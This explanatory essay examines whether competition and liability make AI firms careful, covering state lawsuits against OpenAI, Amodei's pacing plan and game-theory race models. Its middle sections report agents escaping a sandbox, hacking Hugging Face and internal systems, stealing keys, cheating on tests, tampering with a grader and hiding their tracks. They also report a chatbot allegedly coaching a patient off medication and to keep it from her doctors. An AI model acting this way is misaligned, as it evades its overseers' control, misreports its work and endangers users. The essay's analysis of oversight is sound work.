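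Huang goes further than Zuckerberg. He said in September that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety should not release it, and that one that feels its AI is becoming uncontrollable should pause, fix the problem and continue. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* quotes him as saying, "The market forces are already there." He regards safety as an engineering problem and doesn't think companies have to choose between speed and safety. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) reports that he also said labs unable to control their systems should shut down.

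Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view. Xataka's *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia* points out that Nvidia's strategy relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that regulation would hurt these more than the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. That doesn't make Huang wrong, but a bigger problem is that his rule depends on how confident a firm feels, and a firm in a hurry can become confident sooner. Xataka also recalls that in 2024 faulty software from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike's strong commercial reasons to avoid such a failure did not prevent it.

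Some other executives doubt that the incentive exists. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, believes AI companies have little reason to slow down individually, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

### What a delay costs

Caution can also hurt people. If a better model would catch a dangerous drug combination or find a bug in hospital software, an extra month of testing leaves people without that help when they need it. Hardly anyone blames the company, because the victims don't know that a better model existed.

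Delaying a better model could leave many people exposed to harm. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If, purely for illustration, a new model would save one in 100,000 of them from a serious harm that the old model would miss, that would be 3,000 people a week, and a four-week delay would leave 12,000 without that protection.

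The same arithmetic applies to defects. Suppose the new model may have a hidden flaw that seriously harms one user in 100,000, that four weeks of testing would certainly find it, and that nobody would otherwise notice it for a year. Releasing the flawed model early would harm 156,000 people. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is more than 12,000 divided by 156,000, or about 8%. The chance would have to be higher if the flaw were less serious or the test less reliable.

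This argument works best against long delays that are unlikely to reveal a problem. It is weaker when users already have a good model, because they miss only the improvement, and in 2026 the next model was often only weeks away. A limited preview, like Argon's, can also deliver some of the benefit early. The argument fails when the risk is an irreversible disaster, because no number of slightly better health answers would make up for it.

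### Harms that customers and courts punish

Zuckerberg's mechanism works only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the model and punishes the firm. Customers do this best when they suffer the damage themselves. If a shop rented a programming agent and the agent deleted its order database, the owner would see the loss the same day, find the command in the agent's log and pay for the repair. She could move to a rival's agent within a week, and would probably warn other shops. Competition makes the punishment stronger here, since a monopoly's customer would have no rival to switch to.

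Courts can act against a firm when the customer no longer can. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping her medication. According to IBTimes UK, her parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT wrote a day-by-day plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days and urged her to keep it from her doctors. The schedule and the low drug level found after her death link the advice to the harm unusually directly. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model, GPT-4o. No court has tested the claims.

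The lawyers for Wan's family also point out that, under OpenAI's published guide to model behaviour, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice carries less weight. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard that Wan needed. If they are right, the comparison is decent evidence that liability affects design, because copyright owners are organised and sue often. It also suggests that firms build their strongest safeguards for the people most likely to sue them.

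Wan's case also shows a limit of customer pressure. If the allegations are true, she trusted the chatbot until the end, so she had no reason to switch. The agreeableness that makes a chatbot pleasant to use can also make it dangerous. Seven private suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A firm that competes for users' attention may gain from such a trait, at least until it is sued.

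### Harms that they miss

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agent in an environment it believed was isolated. The agent escaped by exploiting a software flaw and reached the internet, according to a letter that Iowa and other states sent to OpenAI in August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The letter cites a Reuters story in which sources said OpenAI did not notice for a week.

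OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish it for this. ChatGPT worked as well as before, and the company harmed, Hugging Face, had not bought the agent. The accident also happened in a test, before customers had a product to reject. Hugging Face could at least identify who was responsible and might sue. Both are much harder when a harm is spread thinly over millions of people or takes years to appear. If heavy use of chatbots slowly weakened students' reasoning, for example, no student could show how much of the loss came from Gemini, ChatGPT or something else.

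Liability also deters a firm less when the harm would exceed the firm's wealth. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion has a new model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and an extra month of testing would remove the risk at a cost of $1 billion. The test is worthwhile for society because it prevents an expected loss of $5 billion. But the firm can lose no more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it saves money by skipping the test. A court could not fix this afterwards by awarding a larger sum, because the firm could not pay it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) already raises the prospect of bankruptcy over far smaller harms.

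### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

The best current evidence on liability comes from the lawsuits that nine American states filed against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued first, on June 1. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability (responsibility for a defective product even without carelessness) and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

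Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14 with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one release to the next with too little testing.

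OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. It offered to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In private cases, it has also disputed that its product caused the harm. For example, it blamed the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports.

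The suits show that liability is a real threat. Courts have rejected chatbot makers' attempts to use Section 230, the law that long protected internet companies from suits over what their users post, according to TNW (2026). In August, two months after Florida sued and with many private cases pending, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The threat of liability may have been one reason, but OpenAI was also under pressure from regulators and the press. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

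No state has yet won a verdict, so the suits don't establish whether ChatGPT caused the harms or whether OpenAI tested it too little. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations may predate ChatGPT's version for teenagers. A trial might bring out internal documents on what OpenAI's testers found and how long they had, which would be far better evidence about the race than the complaints.

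It is also unclear whether these suits would make firms safer or only lead them to disclose less. A company can reduce its risk of being sued over false safety promises by promising less. Florida's lawyers used Sam Altman's warnings about AI against OpenAI when they asked for an injunction in September, and the eight states cite what OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face. A firm's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should admit fewer dangers and publish less detailed model cards.

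Another weakness of lawsuits is delay. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023, and the big settlement came in August 2026. In late 2026, Google released four models in seven weeks. At that pace, an AI firm could release many models before it paid for harm caused by the first.

The states don't seem to trust damages to deal with the largest risks. They want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Florida has asked for a ban on developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. Such orders would be regulation by a judge, with little role for Huang's market forces.

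Google is not a defendant in the nine cases, but it has reason to follow them. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction in minors and awarded a combined $381 million, TNW reports. Forty-two attorneys general also warned Google and other companies about harmful chatbots in December 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. This legal pressure gives Google a good reason to make Gemini safer for teenagers, but a much weaker reason to spend another month checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

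## The case for slowing down together

The threat of lawsuits and lost customers gives an AI firm little reason to spend another month looking for risks of a rare catastrophe. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all said that frontier AI should advance more slowly. They wanted the firms to slow down together, because a firm that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival.

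### Why a firm would not slow down alone

Taking any one company out of the race would slow AI by less than 10%, and might speed it up, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. The company's researchers would move to its rivals, cloud providers would rent the spare chips to other customers, and the leading project would end up with more talent and computing power. If the most safety-conscious firm dropped out, it would also lose its influence on governments, and its collapse would discourage others from being cautious. The 10% figure is a guess, but Anthropic has made a similar argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's remark that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public debate that is missing.

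Even small precautions put a firm at a disadvantage. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much computing power as running them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Suppose two firms have equal computing power and spend all of it on agents that do research. For every 120 units of computing power, a firm that monitors its agents has 100 left to run them, so it does about 17% less research than a rival that doesn't. If both monitor, neither falls behind. The real gap would be smaller, since firms use computing power for many other things, but a safeguard is easier to accept when rivals have to adopt it too.

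A single firm can still prepare for a joint slowdown. Astral Codex Ten suggests that labs promise to pause if all their competitors do, lobby for a government-led slowdown, and work out in advance how a slowdown would operate. Protesters led by Michael Trazzi have marched on the companies' headquarters to demand the conditional promise to pause, and some chief executives have informally said something close to it.

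### What changed Amodei's mind

The most detailed case for a joint slowdown is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12, 2026. Amodei says that the idea "made little sense" in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers very little about the dangers of later models.

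Current models are much better subjects because they are capable enough to go wrong in the ways researchers need to understand. This argument is good for laboratory work but weaker for everything else, since during a pause in 2023 governments could have written laws and firms could have set up the independent checks that Amodei now wants.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. Google's report that autumn found no significant speed-up in its research, so his claim was probably truer of some firms than of others. His second reason is an accident at OpenAI.

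### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the problems were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them escaped from their closed test environment. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that hundreds of them attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They were looking for the test answers, and they also tried to tamper with the automated grader.

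Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how AI agents cooperated closely, delegating work to one another and writing of "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". One agent reasoned that "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then went ahead with an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack another company.

Hugging Face was only the agents' last target. They had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone realising, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They got into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and obtained secret keys, which exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet.

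Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This extrapolation assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly and that safeguards will not. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier.

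There is little doubt about what happened, because OpenAI published its own account, calling this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. It is less clear why the agents did it. OpenAI let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate on its premises, but only for a few days, and limited them to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. There was far too much data for people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI doing the analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The researchers noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident they would have caught them.

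OpenAI responded by pausing some training, isolating its test systems more strictly and expanding its monitoring. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity, and that staff should stop the activity if they can't establish by then that a serious alert is false. OpenAI monitored Astra, its next model, more closely after early tests suggested that it might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

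In September OpenAI paused training again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company had found further incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. In one, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. This did little harm, but nobody had asked them to do it.

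### Harm before release

About 95% of the agents in the July incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so postponing the model's launch by a year would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI acknowledged in an August post, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that building and testing models in-house becomes riskier as their abilities grow.

Other firms have had milder cases. In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments or gave themselves permissions they weren't meant to have. Others made up results or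 tried to cover their tracks. The count doesn't show how often agents behave like this, and most of these cases were presumably harmless. But they make it hard for Google to treat the Hugging Face incident as a problem that only OpenAI has.

Google's rules could allow a similar accident, since its employees can use a model before the company has fully assessed its dangerous abilities. Delaying a launch protects the public from customers who would misuse a model, but it doesn't prevent an agent from escaping from the company's own computers. It may increase that danger if engineers spend the extra months giving the model more work and wider access.

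In one of his replies to Amodei, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He overlooked the harm that a model can do without being released to the public. OpenAI was already withholding the model that attacked Hugging Face.

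Competition also affects how firms use AI internally. A firm that delays a launch loses sales, but a firm that restricts its own agents also loses their help in building the next model. If AI is speeding up research, restricting agents could set a firm further back than delaying a launch. Customers and most other outsiders would see no difference between the two kinds of caution.

### What an extra year would buy

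Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on safety. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists four areas in which he wants more work:

- "operational excellence", which roughly means running training and tests without avoidable mistakes
- alignment
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
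- testing and evaluation

The first of these might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, or at least ended it sooner, since OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents for weeks. The others are research problems, and nobody knows whether a year or two is enough to solve them.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

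Each frontier company would host **embedded evaluators**, an outside team such as METR with ongoing, employee-like access. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, mentions offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei proposes this step to address the danger of internal deployment, and Anthropic has committed to it without waiting for other companies.

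Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The METR investigation supports this objection, since OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine and for how long. Permanent evaluators would have more time and access, but without a law the company could still ask them to leave.

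Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. He thinks regulation would work best, because it also covers firms that refuse to cooperate. Since laws take time, he wants companies to start by setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An agreement between competitors could break antitrust law, which is one reason he asks for the government's help.

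Under global coordination, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, to the extent that they can check the other side's compliance.

The last step matters more than its place in the list implies. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slowed further, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that open-source models are widely seen as three to six months behind OpenAI's best. If the leading Chinese models are about that far behind, the first two steps allow a slowdown of at most half a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. He wants to lengthen the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting American models from theft.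 Unless the lead grows, the plan depends on an agreement with Beijing.

Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the offer is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed.

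In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that. He now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, but doesn't really argue for it. The disagreement with Lifland depends on this point, because a year is plenty if alignment mostly needs careful work but far too little if it needs discoveries that nobody has made yet.

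### What his rivals said

The first replies to Amodei's essay came within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published it at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed at 7 p.m.

Altman made the firmest promise, saying that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. The next day he added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. He wrote that AI would still progress rapidly, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

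Musk had suggested another check that summer. He thought competitors should get a week or two to review each new model, because they understand the technology better than officials do and "have an incentive to keep the others honest". But they also have an incentive to delay a rival's launch, so someone neutral would have to decide which complaints were serious.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the evaluators but did not want a few companies in charge. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that the effort needs "broad representation", with room for both closed and open-source models. Microsoft sells other firms' models and trains its own, so it would suffer if a small group of labs set the rules.

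Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". In July, he had already proposed a standards body for frontier AI. It would develop tests, and would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on abilities that matter for national security. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. He thinks the industry would probably have to pay for the new body, so that it could hire excellent engineers and afford the computing power for large tests.

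Industry money would make the body more competent but less independent. The financial regulator has power over stockbrokers partly because the law requires them to join. An AI body that Google or Meta could leave at any time would be much weaker. To prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, the body would also have to inspect companies while they are still training and testing their models.

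Hassabis has had only an advisory role at Google since August, so it is hard to know how far he spoke for the company. He supported Amodei's direction but, unlike Altman, did not promise that his company would let evaluators in. In October, Pichai called for common standards and independent evaluators, which was closer to Hassabis's proposal than to an agreed limit on speed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown altogether.

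### Who would gain from a slower race?

Many critics suspect that the leading firms want to protect their own position. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, wrote, "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic." He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they should restrain. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name".

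They have some grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the sale. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

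The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions whether the evaluators would be independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties are a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose and pay its inspectors, though they don't show that either evaluator is biased.

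Whether pacing would help the leaders depends on the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that every new model needed $50 million of outside tests. That would be about 0.03% of what Google planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026, but a quarter of all the money of a start-up that had raised $200 million. Such a rule would protect large firms. A limit on how fast the best models may improve would instead help companies further back, which could keep moving until they reached the limit. Anthropic would then give up some of its lead. Google, whose models trailed its rivals' when Hassabis endorsed the essay, would have had time to catch up. His support, like Amodei's, may therefore have been either self-interested or sincere.

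Sacks is right that companies can take some precautions without anyone's permission, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they agreed to take in evaluators. But a limit on speed works only if the other leading firms accept it too, and Meta's chief executive had refused. The critics' demands are also hard to satisfy together. Sacks told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, while Gomez objected to competitors making the rules among themselves. A law would meet both complaints better than a private agreement, provided that smaller companies and outside experts had a say in writing it.

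The leaders' motives also have little bearing on whether the danger is real. Huang has accused AI labs of stressing security problems to sell security products. OpenAI does gain when people think its models are powerful, but it gained much less from the news that it had lost control of 1,200 agents and taken weeks to notice.

### Should careful people leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. His advice challenges the idea on which Amodei founded Anthropic, that a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful. If Amodei is wrong, conscientious researchers who stay are mostly helping to speed up the race.

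Amodei's defence is that companies copy safety practices to recruit. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading firm and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His evidence is his own hiring experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

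The same mechanism can support Bengio's position. If companies pay attention when candidates turn them down over safety, they should also notice when experienced employees leave over it. The danger is that only the careful employees will leave. A few resignations at Google would hardly slow Gemini, but they could remove the people most likely to object to a launch or report an escaped agent. Staying is easier to defend for someone who tests models or can stop a training run than for someone whose work mainly makes AI faster, as Robert O'Callahan's work on chips at Google did.

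## Does competition make firms less careful?

The argument that AI firms should slow down together assumes that each firm would be more careful without rivals. Researchers have examined this assumption mainly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theory models can show when a firm benefits from cutting corners, but they can't measure how much risk a real firm such as Google takes.

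### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

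A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, no matter who causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but each precaution uses up some of its lead. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − lead. The follower then succeeds with a probability of almost s − lead, which is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s × (1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays if

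s − lead > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader can raise its safety level, s, as high as lead/e without tempting the follower to overtake, and it never needs more than 1. Its best choice is the smaller of these two numbers, s = min(1, lead/e).

If e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If it chose 0.3, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and would prefer that almost 10% chance of success to the zero it would get from the leader's victory. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose s = 0.6. Less enmity also lets the leader choose a higher safety level. If e = 0.4 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses 0.5. The follower then has no reason to overtake, because it would get 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) by letting the leader win and just under 0.3 by overtaking.

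A lead of 0.2 here means the head start that a team would gain by lowering its safety level by 0.2. No benchmark measures that, so we can't put the real firms into the formula. But the model implies that a close race is the most dangerous kind. If there is any enmity between the teams, a leader whose lead shrinks to zero takes no precautions. In the autumn of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level.

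Real firms plainly take some care. One reason is that the model's race ends once and the winner takes everything, whereas a real firm that is second one month can be first the next. Enmity between firms is also lower than it looks, at least financially, because Google owns part of Anthropic. But people can mind losing for other reasons. DeepMind employees told Robert O'Callahan that Google would probably build AGI better than someone else. They sincerely had a reason to want Google to win, but in the model such a motive does as much damage as greed.

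### More teams and hidden capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens with more teams, and with teams that know less about one another. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and this always lowers the risk. With a maximum of 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

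| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

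In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that it must cut its precautions to stay ahead. Without that information, a team has to weigh a certain loss of safety against a small improvement in its odds of winning, and it often keeps its precautions. When enmity between teams is low, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

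If this were true of real firms, it would be an argument against outside evaluators, because they would tell each company more about the others. But in the model, each team chooses its safety level once and keeps it until the end. A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, an online discussion of the paper that included one of its authors, objects that a lab's investment in safety may rise sharply when its leaders come to believe their own work is dangerous. For such a lab, knowing more about its own progress could reduce the risk. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident are an example of this kind of response, though they came after the damage.

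### When caution can last

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues that this description fits only while the risk of disaster is low. Let W be the value of winning the race to superintelligence, D the loss from a disaster, and q the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If the other side holds back, holding back too is worth 0, and building alone is worth (1 − q) × W − q × D. Building is therefore worse than holding back once q exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is equally bad.

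Above the threshold, the race becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to, and wants to race if it expects the other to race. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on whether the sides trust each other to hold back. The calculation assumes that nothing is lost by going without superintelligence, which many people at the AI companies would dispute. It also includes only two choices, building or not building.

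Fudenberg and Koh finished *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, 12 days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing. In their model, two firms can choose any speed from a full stop (0) to racing (1) and change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's AI stays below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, and it becomes more likely the further AI gets ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

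Pacing means staying level with safety research. Whether pacing lasts depends on three things besides g. The first is the danger of racing, which the economists sum up as an "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster that would cost a racing firm as much as the true, rising rate. The other two are α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

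- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race. Both would earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so either would break an agreement to pace.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- If it is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

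With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider an effective hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off pacing. If its rival always races, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profits by racing at once, and 0.3396 by first slowing down and letting the rival catch up. Racing at once earns only 1.5% more, but that is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

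Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, as do greater danger and more patient firms. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that paces then gives up very little speed. Funding safety research would therefore also help sustain pacing. But if AI is already far ahead of safety research when the firms consider slowing down, the leader keeps racing forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

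In the middle range, hidden progress can ruin an agreement. Suppose a firm's newest model stays secret for six months and g = 0.5. A firm that cheats can race for those six months before its rival notices, gaining a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Above a certain delay, firms do better by cheating, and pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by revealing their internal progress, for instance to evaluators such as METR. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing about rivals' progress makes teams less careful. A team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions, and because it chooses only once, it can't hold back on condition that the rival does too. Google and its rivals can change course at any time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide here. No model shows whether evaluators could detect cheating in time in practice.

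The newer model is limited too, because firms in it choose how fast to go but not how carefully to test. Safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. The firms also care only about their profits. If they cared about the deaths and damage a disaster would cause other people, they would find it easier to slow down.

### How large is the pressure?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the pressure to race. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

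Gan asks how much danger a month of delay would have to remove before a lab would accept it. If one rule bound all three labs and served their joint interest, the answer would be 0.25% of hazard, meaning the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab demands about 8.3%, which has three parts:

- **Impatience, 0.25%.** Profits are worth more if they come sooner.
- **Shared danger, 0.50%.** Each lab counts its own loss in a catastrophe but ignores the losses of the other two.
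- **The contest, 7.5%.** A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of becoming the commercial leader.

In a short calculation, a lab that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% from earlier profits and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. The lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it accepts a month's delay only if the full reduction in danger is at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%.

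| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest while leaving the shared danger in place closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already counted the full danger they add, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. Because the two pressures multiply each other, no exact share for either is very meaningful. Gan averages the two figures and attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest.

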